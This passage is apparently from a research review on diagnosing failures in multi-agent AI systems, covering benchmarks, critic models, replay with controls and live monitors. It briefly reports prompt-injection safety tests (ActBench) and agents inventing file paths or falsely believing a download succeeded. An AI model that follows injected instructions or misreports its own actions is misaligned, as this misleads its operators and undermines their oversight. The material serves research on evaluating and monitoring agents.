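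Other researchers define the step at fault differently. Barke and colleagues look for the first error from which the agent never recovers. In one run, which also appears in Who&When, a coordinating agent first failed with a web-browsing agent, recovered by switching to a file-reading agent, and then failed the task by making up a file path. Who&When labels the early failure as the step at fault, while Barke and colleagues label the invented path. Naagarajan and Streif look for the earliest change to the stored data that makes the correct result unreachable. In the refund run, that would be the payment at step 5, provided the shop can't take the money back. A critic could therefore name the same step in the same run on two benchmarks and be right on only one.

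### Three ways of asking

The creators of Who&When tried three ways of putting the question to a critic.

In the simplest method, the critic reads the whole trace at once and names the agent and step at fault. Seeing how the run ended helps it judge which steps mattered, but in a long trace it can easily miss the one line that caused the failure.

In the step-by-step method, the critic reads the trace up to step 1 and decides whether the decisive mistake has happened yet. If not, it reads up to step 2, and so on until it answers yes. This focuses the critic on one action at a time, but it has to judge each action without seeing what follows, so it may flag a slip that the agent corrects two steps later. The risk of a false alarm also grows with each step. A critic that wrongly flags a sound step 5 per cent of the time will get through 20 sound steps without a false alarm in only 36 per cent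 of runs.

The third method is binary search. The critic reads the trace and decides which half contains the mistake, then does the same with that half, until one step remains. A trace of 29 steps takes five decisions. A single wrong decision discards the half that contains the mistake, so a critic that is right 85 per cent of the time at each decision will find the faulty step in only 44 per cent of runs.

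The costs differ widely. If all steps are equally long, the critic reads the following amounts:

| Method | Steps read in a trace of $n$ steps | For $n = 29$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | $n$ | 29 |
| Step by step | up to $n(n+1)/2$ | up to 435 |
| Binary search | about $2n$ | about 58 |

The benchmark contains runs from 127 agent systems. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) divides the runs into 126 by teams assembled by a program and 58 by Magentic-One, a general-purpose team. The logs average 9 steps in the first group and 29 in the second.

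The most accurate way to identify the agent at fault was to read the whole trace, which gave the right answer in 53.5 per cent of runs, while going step by step was best for identifying the step at fault, with 14.2 per cent correct. The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before they answer, were not accurate enough for practical use either.

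### What newer models score

Newer models do much better. The figures below come from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, who simply asked each model for the answer:

| Critic | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
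| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The best step accuracy in the original tests was 25.5 per cent on short logs and 8.8 per cent on long ones, so the improvement is large. The ranking of the new models means little, however, because the test sets were apparently small. The percentages are consistent with only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If so, Opus 4.8's 39 per cent is 11 runs out of 28, and its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 24 to 58 per cent. The comparison also leaves out the GPT-6 models that Canale and Soulis tested.

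Newer models still identify the agent at fault more reliably than the step. On long logs, Opus 5 found the right agent in more than four runs out of five and the right step in about one out of three. An agent may act many times in a run, so a critic that picks the wrong action can still get credit for naming the right agent. For the shop, knowing the agent might be enough to decide whose instructions to reread, but not which instruction to change.

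Zheng and colleagues think that a critic's internal activations may contain information about a failure that its answers leave out. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, to pick out the faulty step. With the small model Qwen 7B, the best prompting method found the right step in 14 per cent of the short runs, and the probe found it in 48 per cent. But the probe was trained on labelled examples and the model was given none, so part of the probe's lead may come from having learned what the annotators tended to mark.

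Training a critic specifically for attribution also helps. *AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on failures that its developers had labelled through replay or created by inserting faults. The model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, both far larger, by up to 18 per cent on Who&When.

### Giving the critic more to work with

A critic can also fail because the log leaves out information it needs. Who&When logs record what each agent produced but not all the information available to it. In the refund run, such a log might contain only the policy agent's message that late delivery earns 25 per cent. No critic could tell from that message that the folder also held a newer policy.

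*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark that supplies the full context an agent received at each step. Zheng and colleagues cite it as evidence that complete traces can substantially improve attribution. An organisation that wants reliable diagnoses therefore has to store its agents' inputs as well as their outputs before anything goes wrong.

The system that Barke and colleagues built at Microsoft gives the critic a list of broken rules in addition to the trace. It works as follows:

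1. Software converts the log into a standard format.
2. An AI model reads the descriptions of the agent's tools, and the organisation's policy if there is one, and writes constraints that every run should satisfy.
3. At each step, the model adds constraints that follow from what has happened so far.
4. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a test to carry out. A program runs the test if the data are structured, and an AI model judges it otherwise.
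5. Software records every violation with the step number and the evidence.
6. A critic reads the trace and the violations, then names the critical step and one of nine causes. It may overrule a violation that it finds unconvincing.

In one run, a shopping agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. A constraint check counted the options in the tool's reply and got a different number, which gave the critic a specific place to look for the error.

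The paper reports an average improvement of 75 per cent in locating the step. That figure compares the system with an adapted version of the Who&When method. A plain GPT-5 critic is a tougher opponent, and the gains over it are smaller:

| Source of the failed runs | Median length in steps | Plain GPT-5 critic | With the added evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
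| Cloud incident response | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from earlier benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The right-hand column shows the best of several configurations for each row, which slightly overstates the system's performance. In the cloud incidents, the best configuration used only a checklist of questions about possible causes, not the violations. Those runs are also easy, because a critic that picks one of three steps at random will often be right. The clearest benefit is in retail, where a written policy gave the system firm rules to check. A diagnosis cost about 5 cents with the plain critic and 18 cents with the cheaper version of the constraint checks.

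A real violation can still lead the critic to the wrong cause. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and based the rest of its plan on that mistake. The critic's evidence was mostly about a content filter that blocked the agent at step 51, and the critic blamed the filter. The same could happen in the refund run, where a rule that payments must match the current policy would be broken at step 5, three steps after the policy agent opened the wrong file.

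### Letting the team find its own fault

*POIROT* tests a protocol in which the agents that did the work attribute the failure themselves, whereas the critics described so far are all outside the team. First, an AI model lists every component that could be at fault, including equipment, data feeds and people. Each agent then reviews its own part in the run and notes anything suspicious about the others. In the full version, the agents also read one another's reviews and question one another. Finally, each agent votes privately for one component, several or none.

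Software adds up the votes and gives each one a weight

$$w_i = 0.25 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{N}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of components and $d_i$ counts the components on which agent $i$'s vote differs from a vote for itself alone. If the refund team had five components (three agents, the document folder and the payment service), an agent that blamed only itself would get a weight of 0.75. An agent that blamed only one other component would get 0.55. The idea is that an agent knows its own part best.

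On 121 of the short Who&When runs, the full protocol with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the agent at fault in 57.9 per cent of cases, against 30.6 per cent for a single critic using the same model. The single critic was a weak baseline, though, because most of these teams had three agents and a random guess would have been right about 36 per cent of the time. The scoring also favoured the protocol, whose software always names exactly as many components as there were real faults, whereas the single critic could lose the point by naming none or too many. The newer models in Zheng and colleagues' comparison found the agent at fault in 57 to 67 per cent of short runs without voting.

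The more useful result concerns what happens when the agents talk to each other. One test used a simulated trading firm with twelve agents and one inserted fault per run. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the accuracy was as follows:

| What the agents had done before voting | Right component |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the run on their own | 85% |
| Also read one another's reviews | 36% |
| Also questioned one another | 67% |
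| No vote, a single outside critic | 54% |

The firm's data feed contained financial results from after the simulated date, which was odd but harmless. Many agents mentioned this in their reviews, but those that voted alone mostly ignored it and named the real fault. After reading that other agents suspected the analyst who used the feed, they added that analyst to their votes, and the innocent analyst received as many votes as the culprit. The twelve agents never all cast identical votes when they worked alone, but they did in 55 per cent of runs after sharing their reviews. An organisation that uses several critics should therefore collect their verdicts before letting them read one another's reviews.

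In a second test, set in a simulated rehabilitation clinic for children, the single critic found the exact fault in only 2 of the 60 cases that involved the doctor agent, which acts first. It typically blamed a later participant or nobody. The voting protocol found the exact fault in 15. In another 50 cases, a parent had pressed the team for more sessions than the treatment plan allowed. Agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the exact fault in 31 of these, and agents running on GPT-OSS 20B found it in none. A critic that overlooks human influence could make it seem that the agents alone caused a failure.

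### Labels made by inserting an error

All these scores depend on labels, and one way to get reliable labels is to cause the failures on purpose. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs built this way, covering text, images and video. *ReCast* (2026) describes the procedure, in which the developers take a successful run, insert one error at a chosen step, let the run continue and keep it only if it fails.

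The label then nearly satisfies the formal definition, because the original run shows what happens without the error. The match is not exact, since some of these runs might have failed by chance after that point even without the inserted error.

The greater difficulty is that a critic may be able to recognise an inserted error as an insertion. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for clues that would let a critic find the labelled step without understanding the run. One was the step's position. A rule that always picks the last step for some agent systems and the second-to-last for others is right in 51.4 per cent of the 6,257 text runs.

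The wording of a step was another clue to the error. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that weighs the words of each step without comparing it with other steps. It found the inserted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays a text game about household tasks, and in 95 per cent of runs of another system, smolagents. On the ALFAgent runs, GPT-4.1 scored 59 per cent, Claude Sonnet 5 57 per cent and o3 56 per cent. The inserted text may state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader would notice it without any context, or it may carry traces of how the developers inserted it. The tests do not distinguish between these explanations.

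The danger is greatest for critics that learn from such labels. In the ALFAgent runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stops right after the inserted error. Small Qwen models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100 per cent. When the researchers filled the empty reasoning fields with ordinary remarks about the task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 98 or 99 points, and one with 8 billion lost 31 to 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9, so their lower scores on these runs are much more trustworthy.

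Natural failures help check whether a method relies on traces left by inserted errors. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both natural and inserted failures, Xu and Gao found that a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3 per cent overall. The classifier led by 66 to 48 per cent on inserted errors, while GPT-4.1 led by 55 to 20 on natural failures. Much of that difference may reflect the kinds of task, since every coding failure in the test was inserted. The gains of *AgenTracer* deserve some confidence because the failures in Who&When occurred naturally. Although it learned partly from inserted faults, traces of insertion can't have helped it there.

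### The last-step shortcut

A critic can also score well by guessing from position when nobody has inserted an error. Naagarajan and Streif built a set of failures from τ-bench, a simulation of airline and retail customer service. In most of these runs, the agent made no harmful change but gave up and passed the customer to a human while the correct result was still within reach. No step had ruined these runs, so the researchers followed a convention and labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end.

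A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right in 67 to 96 per cent of the failures in the three groups of runs where giving up was most common. Every critic they tested scored lower on those groups. The shortcut does not work everywhere, as this comparison shows:

| Failed runs | Best fixed-position rule | Best critic they tested (labels not explained) | Best published result |
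|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, Llama 8B agent | Last step, 96% | 12% | – |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 8B agent | Last step, 88% | 53% | – |
| τ-bench airline, Qwen agent | Last step, 15% | 32% | – |
| Who&When, short logs | First step, 16% | 30% | 52% |
| Who&When, long logs | Last step, 12% | 17% | 28% |

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a critic's lead over the best such rule in place of its raw accuracy:

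$$L = \text{accuracy of the critic} - \text{accuracy of the best position rule}$$

By this measure, the best published result on the short Who&When logs scores 36 points, which still shows real skill. The 8.8 per cent from the original tests on long logs scores below zero, because always naming the last step gets 12 per cent.

A critic can score low in the table without having misread the run. GPT-4o tended to name an early cause, while the label marked the step where the agent gave up. When the researchers explained their labelling convention to another critic, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy on one airline group rose from 41 to 85 per cent. It had read the same runs both times, so its earlier low score came mostly from using a different definition of "decisive".

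The researchers also checked how many failures had a step after which the correct result was no longer possible. Replay confirmed such a step in only 66 of 596 failures (11 per cent). The share varied widely by task. For the same agent, it was 2 per cent in retail and 36 per cent in the airline simulation, and it was 87 per cent in a telephone-support simulation with GPT-4.1. On the failures with a confirmed step, always naming the last step did little better than guessing. If a benchmark doesn't report this share, its users can't tell how many of its labels identify a cause rather than follow a convention.

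### When people disagree about the step

Human annotators do not always agree on the step either. For TraceElephant, three people with experience of debugging agent teams first worked independently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. The scale reads like that of kappa. The three annotators reached 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step. They then discussed their differences until they agreed on every case. The final labels look unanimous, but some of them record the outcome of an argument that could have gone the other way.

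Clear categories help annotators agree. Three annotators who sorted 30 failures from Barke and colleagues' study by cause agreed with an average kappa of 0.89. They had a written list of causes with yes-or-no questions for doubtful cases, though, and choosing among nine causes is easier than choosing one step out of a hundred.

One way to handle disagreement between annotators is to record it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that annotators can reasonably differ because they have different ideas of how the task should have gone. In its benchmark, three experts mark every step that they think contributed to the failure, and each step gets a consensus rate, the share of experts who marked it. If all three marked step 2 in the refund run and one also marked step 5, the rates would be 100 and 33 per cent. A critic that named step 5 would then have given a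 minority answer rather than a wrong one. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) also allows several labels per run in SymFail, a collection of 536 failed runs by three agent systems that each attempted the same 200 web tasks.

Disagreement between experts limits the score a critic should be expected to reach. If two experts choose the same step in only 75 per cent of runs, a critic as good as either should score about 75 per cent against the other's labels. A critic that scored 95 per cent would have learned that expert's habits or a shortcut.

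Label scores are a fair way to compare two critics if both answered the same question about the same runs and both beat the best rule that picks a step by its position alone. The scores can't show that the labelled step was the only place to intervene, or that a critic's proposed correction would work. Testing a correction requires replaying the run with the change made. The scores also don't measure how critics handle successful runs, because benchmarks such as Who&When contain only failed ones.

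That last limit matters when an organisation combines detection with attribution. In the earlier example, a critic flagged 6,860 of 100,000 runs, but only 1,960 of those were faulty. Suppose the critic then names a step in every flagged run and is right in half of the faulty ones, which is about as good as the newest models on short logs. It will produce 980 correct diagnoses, or 14 per cent of all its diagnoses. Another 980 will name the wrong step, and 4,900 will blame an agent for a failure that never happened.

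## Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

Rereading the flagged traces would not reliably show the shop which 980 diagnoses name the right step and which 980 name the wrong one. A trace records only what happened in a run. To find the cause of a failure, the shop also needs to know what would have happened if one thing had been different.

Patterns across many traces don't establish what caused a failure either. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows this with ActBench, a set of safety tests in which agents meet malicious instructions. In 85 per cent of the runs where the attack worked, the instructions had arrived in a reply from an online service rather than in local data such as a file. But 85 per cent of all the tests delivered the instructions that way, so the same figure would have appeared even if agents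 were no more vulnerable to service replies than to local data. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of success through a service reply were 1.15 times the odds through local data, with a margin of error from 0.63 to 2.02, so the real difference could go in either direction.

### The limit of rereading

Even a perfect reader will make mistakes when two causes leave similar traces. Suppose the policy agent opened last year's policy, and the log leaves out the folder listing. The agent may have ignored the dates in the listing, or the listing may have shown no dates. The shop would need better instructions in the first case and better file names in the second.

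Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, calculated how often a critic must choose the wrong repair in such a situation. Let $\lambda$ be the probability of the first cause before anyone looks at the evidence, and let $P_1(x)$ and $P_2(x)$ be the probabilities of finding evidence $x$ under each cause. The overlap of the evidence is

$$\beta_0 = \sum_x \sqrt{P_1(x)\,P_2(x)}$$

It is 0 if the evidence reveals the cause and 1 if the evidence is equally likely under both. A critic that only re-analyses this evidence will choose the wrong repair with a probability $p$ of at least

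$$p \ge \lambda(1-\lambda)\,\beta_0^2$$

If the two causes are equally likely and the overlap is 0.8, the critic will be wrong at least 16 per cent of the time. A larger model or a second reading can bring the error rate closer to 16 per cent but not below it.

New evidence can. If the critic runs $n$ further checks with overlaps $\rho_1$ to $\rho_n$, the best possible error rate is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta_0\,\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_n$$

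In the example, three checks with an overlap of 0.5 each bring this down to 5 per cent. A replay can serve as one of these checks if its result depends on the cause. The shop could restore the run to just before step 2, add dates to the listing and have the policy agent choose again several times. If the agent now opens the current policy, the missing dates are the better explanation.

Wang and colleagues also measured how well a critic diagnoses faults by reading alone. They inserted one fault into each of 1,354 coding-agent runs that had succeeded before the change and failed after it. The critic offered about three possible kinds of fault per run, and the right one was among them 98.7 per cent of the time. It named the exact step in only 36.9 per cent of runs, and a step no more than one away in 57.3 per cent. Some near misses are harmless, because when the fault was a missing action,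 the critic tended to name the message right after the gap.

Replay can also remove steps that weren't needed to reproduce a failure. Wang and colleagues had a critic propose a short selection of steps from a failed run, executed only those, let the agent finish from there and checked whether it failed the same tests. One run had 103 steps and failed 14 tests. The researchers rejected two selections, one of 8 steps and one of 12, because each reproduced only 5 of the failures. Another 12-step selection reproduced all 14. The procedure found a shorter version for 79 per cent of 298 failed runs, typically cutting about 129 steps to 8. A person or critic looking for the cause then has far less to read.

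### Why a successful replay needs a control

Agents can get different results on the same task, so a run that succeeds after a correction might have succeeded without it. *Repair or Resample?* repeated 54 successful runs three times each under the same settings, and 39 of them failed in at least one repeat.

Luck can also make a failure look repaired. Restarting failed tasks up to three times, with no diagnosis, fixed 6.9 per cent of the 536 failures in the same study. In one task, the agents had to find how often New Year's Eve had been snowy in Chicago between 2014 and 2023. They never found the weather data, but on a rerun they gave an answer of 30 per cent, based on general historical patterns, and it passed the outcome test.

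Canale and Soulis deal with luck by giving every correction a control, much as a drug trial gives some patients a placebo. Their test works as follows:

1. The critic reads the whole trace, knowing that the run failed but not why. It names one step and one replacement action.
2. Software rebuilds the state before that step by repeating every earlier action, and checks that each result matches the recording byte for byte.
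3. It carries out the critic's action in place of the original one.
4. The same agent continues alone until it finishes or runs out of steps, and an outcome test checks the final state.
5. The software does this five times with the critic's action and five times with the agent's original action.

If $s(t,a)$ is the number of successes in five continuations after action $a$ at step $t$, the score is

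$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{s(t,a')}{5} - \frac{s(t,a_t)}{5}$$

where $a'$ is the critic's action and $a_t$ the original one. The critic can't pass advice to the agent, because the software deletes free-text explanations from the replacement action. Any improvement has to come from the action itself.

The control makes a visible difference to the results:

| Critic | Success after the critic's action | Success after the original action | Causal repair, in points |
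|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | 4.5% | +51.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.2% | 10.9% | +42.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | 11.6% | +36.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 2.6% | +42.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | 2.2% | +32.3 |

Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.1 by almost 7 points after subtracting the cases in which the agent could recover without help. Without this control, Fable 5.1 would appear slightly better, because it more often chose steps from which the agent could recover by itself. At steps picked at random, 27.7 per cent of continuations succeeded when the agent repeated its own action.

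Wang and colleagues report that changing one step repaired 50.3 per cent of their 298 failures. They counted a repair only if it worked twice, which excludes some lucky runs. But they had no control, so it is unknown how many of the repaired runs would have succeeded twice without the change.

### What 13 critics could repair

To find failures worth diagnosing, Canale and Soulis had small models attempt tasks in a simulated online shop's back office. The agents handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. The tasks contained traps such as outdated policies, customers with the same name, a yearly cap on compensation and delivery dates that appeared only in handwriting on a scanned slip. Of 792 first attempts, 78 led to failures that recurred when the agent started the task over. The researchers kept the 62 in which the agent seldom recovered after repeating its first irreversible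 action. These runs averaged 66 steps.

Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points, with a margin of error from +40 to +63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences among the 13 critics was statistically significant after Canale and Soulis corrected for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, about four of the 78 would look significant by chance even if all the critics were equally good. But the study is too small to show that they are equally good. Canale and Soulis estimate that it would take about 84 failures to distinguish two critics 10 points apart, and about 337 to distinguish two that are 5 points apart.

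For five of the failures, no critic produced a repair in any continuation. Some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single action may not be able to undo. The average repair was only 13 points when the outcome test found three or more kinds of error in the final state. It was 73.5 points when the agent had left out a refund and the e-mail about it, probably because one well-placed action prompted the agent to do both.

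Always choosing the last step scores well on some labelled benchmarks but badly here. When the researchers forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the final action of every run, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. The last step is still sometimes the right choice. When critics chose it freely, in 117 diagnoses, the correction worked in 90 per cent of the continuations, mostly because the agent had finished with one thing left undone.

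Average scores are also more consistent than individual diagnoses. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice and averaged +37.1 and +33.5, but it chose the same step only 74 per cent of the time, and its score on a given failure changed by 21 points on average. An organisation investigating a single incident should therefore ask for several diagnoses and replay each one.

### One e-mail, five different results

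The refund case in which corrections one step apart had opposite effects shows how the score works. A customer, Louis Michel, had asked for compensation for late deliveries. The agent, running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, paid four refunds at steps 39 to 42, sent an e-mail at step 43 and closed the task at step 44. The only fault the outcome test found was that the required e-mail was missing or incomplete.

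| Critics | Replacement action | Successes with it | Successes with the original action | Causal repair, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, including Grok 4.7 | Step 43: send a different e-mail | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | Step 43: send a different e-mail | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Step 34: look up one order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
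| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Step 34: look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced a refund that had been correct. The shop can't reverse a refund, so every continuation was bound to fail. Repeating the original refund worked better because the agent still had to write the e-mail and sometimes wrote one that passed. Replay shows that acting on the diagnosis of step 42 would have made things worse, whereas a label-based benchmark might have treated it as a near miss.

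Three of the four Claude models chose step 34, but they did not all choose the same action there. Fable 5.1 and Haiku 5.5 looked up one order, after which the agent succeeded three times out of five. Sonnet 5.5 looked up a different order, after which the agent succeeded once out of five. With only five continuations per action, the smaller gaps in the table mean little by themselves. If two actions were equally good and three of their ten continuations succeeded, all three successes would come from the same action about one time in six.

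### What a successful repair proves

A successful repair shows that a different action at that step can change the outcome, but not that the failure began there. A critic would get full credit for any of the four corrections to the refund team's run. Canale and Soulis therefore recommend using labels as well as replay when the aim is to learn why agents fail.

A critic can repair a run without understanding what went wrong. More than half of the 62 failures involved images, and two of the critics could read only text. They still scored +42.4 and +39.4 on those failures, close to the average of +39.3 for all critics, because telling the agent to open an image it had ignored was often enough to fix the run.

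*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats every diagnosis from a log as an untested hypothesis. The system changes an instruction or plan at the suspected step and runs the agents again from there. The researchers found that several different changes could each repair the same failure, and they argue that searching for a single step to blame is often ill-posed. In one run, a team of agents tried four plans in a row. It scrolled through a website to find a page under one plan and used the site's calendar under the next, and each attempt failed for a different reason.

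A failed repair is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as refuted only if the agents faithfully carried out the change and the run still failed. If the agents ignored the new instruction, the replay doesn't test the diagnosis. Their tests confirmed or refuted 30 to 60 per cent of the diagnoses, depending on the difficulty of the tasks, and left the rest unresolved. A correction can also fail because it doesn't suit the agent that continues from it, even when the diagnosis is right.

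### Stepping in before the failure

In a second test, the critic watches a run as it unfolds. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, it can let the agent proceed or replace the action with another. It can step in only once per run and doesn't know how the run will end. Canale and Soulis tested five critics on a mix of the 62 failing runs and 25 that were heading for success. They again measured the gains below against repeating the agent's original action.

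| Critic | Stepped in on failing runs | False alarms on sound runs | Gain on failing runs, live | Gain on the same runs, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | +45.5 | +47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +43.5 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | +35.5 | +32.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | +32.9 | +37.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +30.6 | +45.2 |

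The critics intervened in nearly every failing run but raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 points. They were much better at detecting problems than at choosing actions that would prevent them.

False alarms did no measurable harm. The critic usually issued a refund or sent an e-mail in place of the agent's own, and the agent then completed the task anyway. Canale and Soulis still deduct 5 points for each intervention because interruptions have drawbacks in practice. The false-alarm rates are uncertain because there were so few sound runs. Haiku 5.5's single false alarm in 25 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to 20 per cent.

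The critics might have done well simply by leaving Qwen 3.8 Flash's runs alone and stepping in on all the others, since Qwen had produced 18 of the 25 sound runs and none of the failing ones. To check this, the researchers added six more successful runs by the weaker agents. Critics raised false alarms in 8 per cent of cases when watching a weaker agent succeed, and in 18 per cent when watching Qwen succeed. Critics that simply distrusted the weaker agents would have raised false alarms more often for them than for Qwen.

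The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores for explaining failures and for preventing them was 14.5 points, with a margin of error from 5 to 23. Lack of opportunity doesn't explain the gap, because the model could have stepped in live at 90 per cent of the steps it named afterwards. A more likely reason is that it tended to step in early. In 40 per cent of the runs, it acted before the step it named when diagnosing the finished run, and 81 per cent of its interventions made the agent read something, compared with 41 to 48 per cent for the other critics. The live critic couldn't see the rest of the trace and didn't know that the run would fail, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered more.

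An organisation choosing a live monitor should therefore test it live. No other critic beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with freely available weights, by more than the margin of error. The same model had also produced 41 of the 62 failures as the subject agent, though it ran without extended reasoning in that role.

### Small agents in one simulated office

All the subject agents in these tests were small models, and stronger ones may fail in other ways. Canale and Soulis ran their strongest agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, through 210 attempts at late-delivery tasks to collect failures. Only three failures recurred, and in all three the agent usually succeeded when it repeated its own action during a replay. None could serve as a test, so nobody yet knows whether critics can repair the rarer failures of stronger agents.

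The setting is also narrow. All the runs took place in one simulated office, and nearly all the failures came from late deliveries and recalls, because the agents rarely failed when dealing with damaged stock.

The critics also differed in how much reasoning they could do before answering. The researchers capped each answer at 64,000 tokens and ran the Claude models below their highest reasoning setting, because at that setting they could run out of tokens before answering. With a higher cap and the highest setting, Haiku 5.5's score rose from +32.3 to +47.4, which would have moved it from last place to fourth. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of tokens on seven failures and scored zero on each. It would have come first, with +53.1, if only the failures it answered were counted.

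### Dividing the cause among several steps

Changing one action at a time works poorly when a failure requires two mistakes. Suppose the payment agent in the refund team sometimes checks the percentage against the current policy. The shop then overpays only if the policy agent opens the old file and the payment agent skips its check.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) proposes a way to divide the effect on the outcome among a run's steps. The method returns to a step, has the same model decide again from the same information, and lets the run continue, so it doesn't need a critic to suggest a better action. Repeating this many times shows how much the chance of failure depends on that step.

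Repeating a step also makes the agent redo all its later decisions, which complicates the diagnosis. For example, an agent might look up an order, decide whether to grant a refund and then pay it, with the decision going wrong half the time. Repeating the lookup halves the failure rate, although the lookup was fine, because the agent then makes the decision again. Repeating the decision also halves it, but repeating the payment changes nothing. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose repetition clearly changes the outcome, which here is the decision.

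For failures with several causes, the method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of failure when the steps in the set $S$ keep their recorded actions and the agent decides all the others again. With two steps, A and B, the share of A is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A,B) - v(B)\big]$$

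This averages the effect of A's mistake when B is open and when B's mistake is already fixed in place. In Shah's example, the run fails only if both steps go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent decides again. So $v(\varnothing) = 0.09$, $v(A) = v(B) = 0.3$ and $v(A,B) = 1$, which gives

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.30) = 0.455$$

Steps A and B get equal shares of the full effect of 0.91. In simulation, the method estimated their shares at 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for a third step that played no part. Looking at one step at a time would have counted part of the effect twice, because repeating A along with everything after it lowers the chance of failure by 0.91 and repeating B lowers it by 0.70, for a total of 1.61.

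Shah tested the estimates only on artificial models with known answers. The computation required also grows quickly with the length of the run. A run of 66 steps has more than $10^{19}$ possible sets $S$, so the method has to rely on a random sample.

The method also misses mistakes that the agent always makes, because it finds only steps at which the agent might have acted differently by chance. If the policy agent opens the old file every time, letting it decide again changes nothing, and the step gets no share of the failure. To find such a mistake, someone has to supply the correct action, as the critics did in Canale and Soulis's tests.

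### Whether the restored run is really the same

Replaying a run depends on restoring the earlier state exactly, which is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, restored them, and compared each continuation with the original run. They replaced the agent with a fixed script, so any difference had to come from the environment. Every restored state had the same digital fingerprint as the saved one. Even so, the continuation diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent.

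A program draws its random numbers from a long fixed sequence, and the saved state did not include the original run's position in that sequence. The restored copy started again from the beginning, so different tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved and restored the position as well, all 24 continuations matched.

Only comparing the restored copies with the original run exposed the error. The five copies of each state matched one another in all 24 cases because they all started from the same wrong state. The task's final grade didn't reveal the error either, because the script retried failed calls until they worked and got the same grade every time. Whether such differences would change a real agent's behaviour has not been measured.

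*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) found similar problems when replaying 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and web apps. Liu and Lu repeated the recorded actions and checked whether the printed output, the databases and the final verdict matched the original run. All three matched in 42 runs with the original settings, and in 68 when the random number generator was reset before every step. Most of that difference came from trivial mismatches, such as a different expiry time in a login message. In four runs, however, the databases differed even though the output and the verdict matched.

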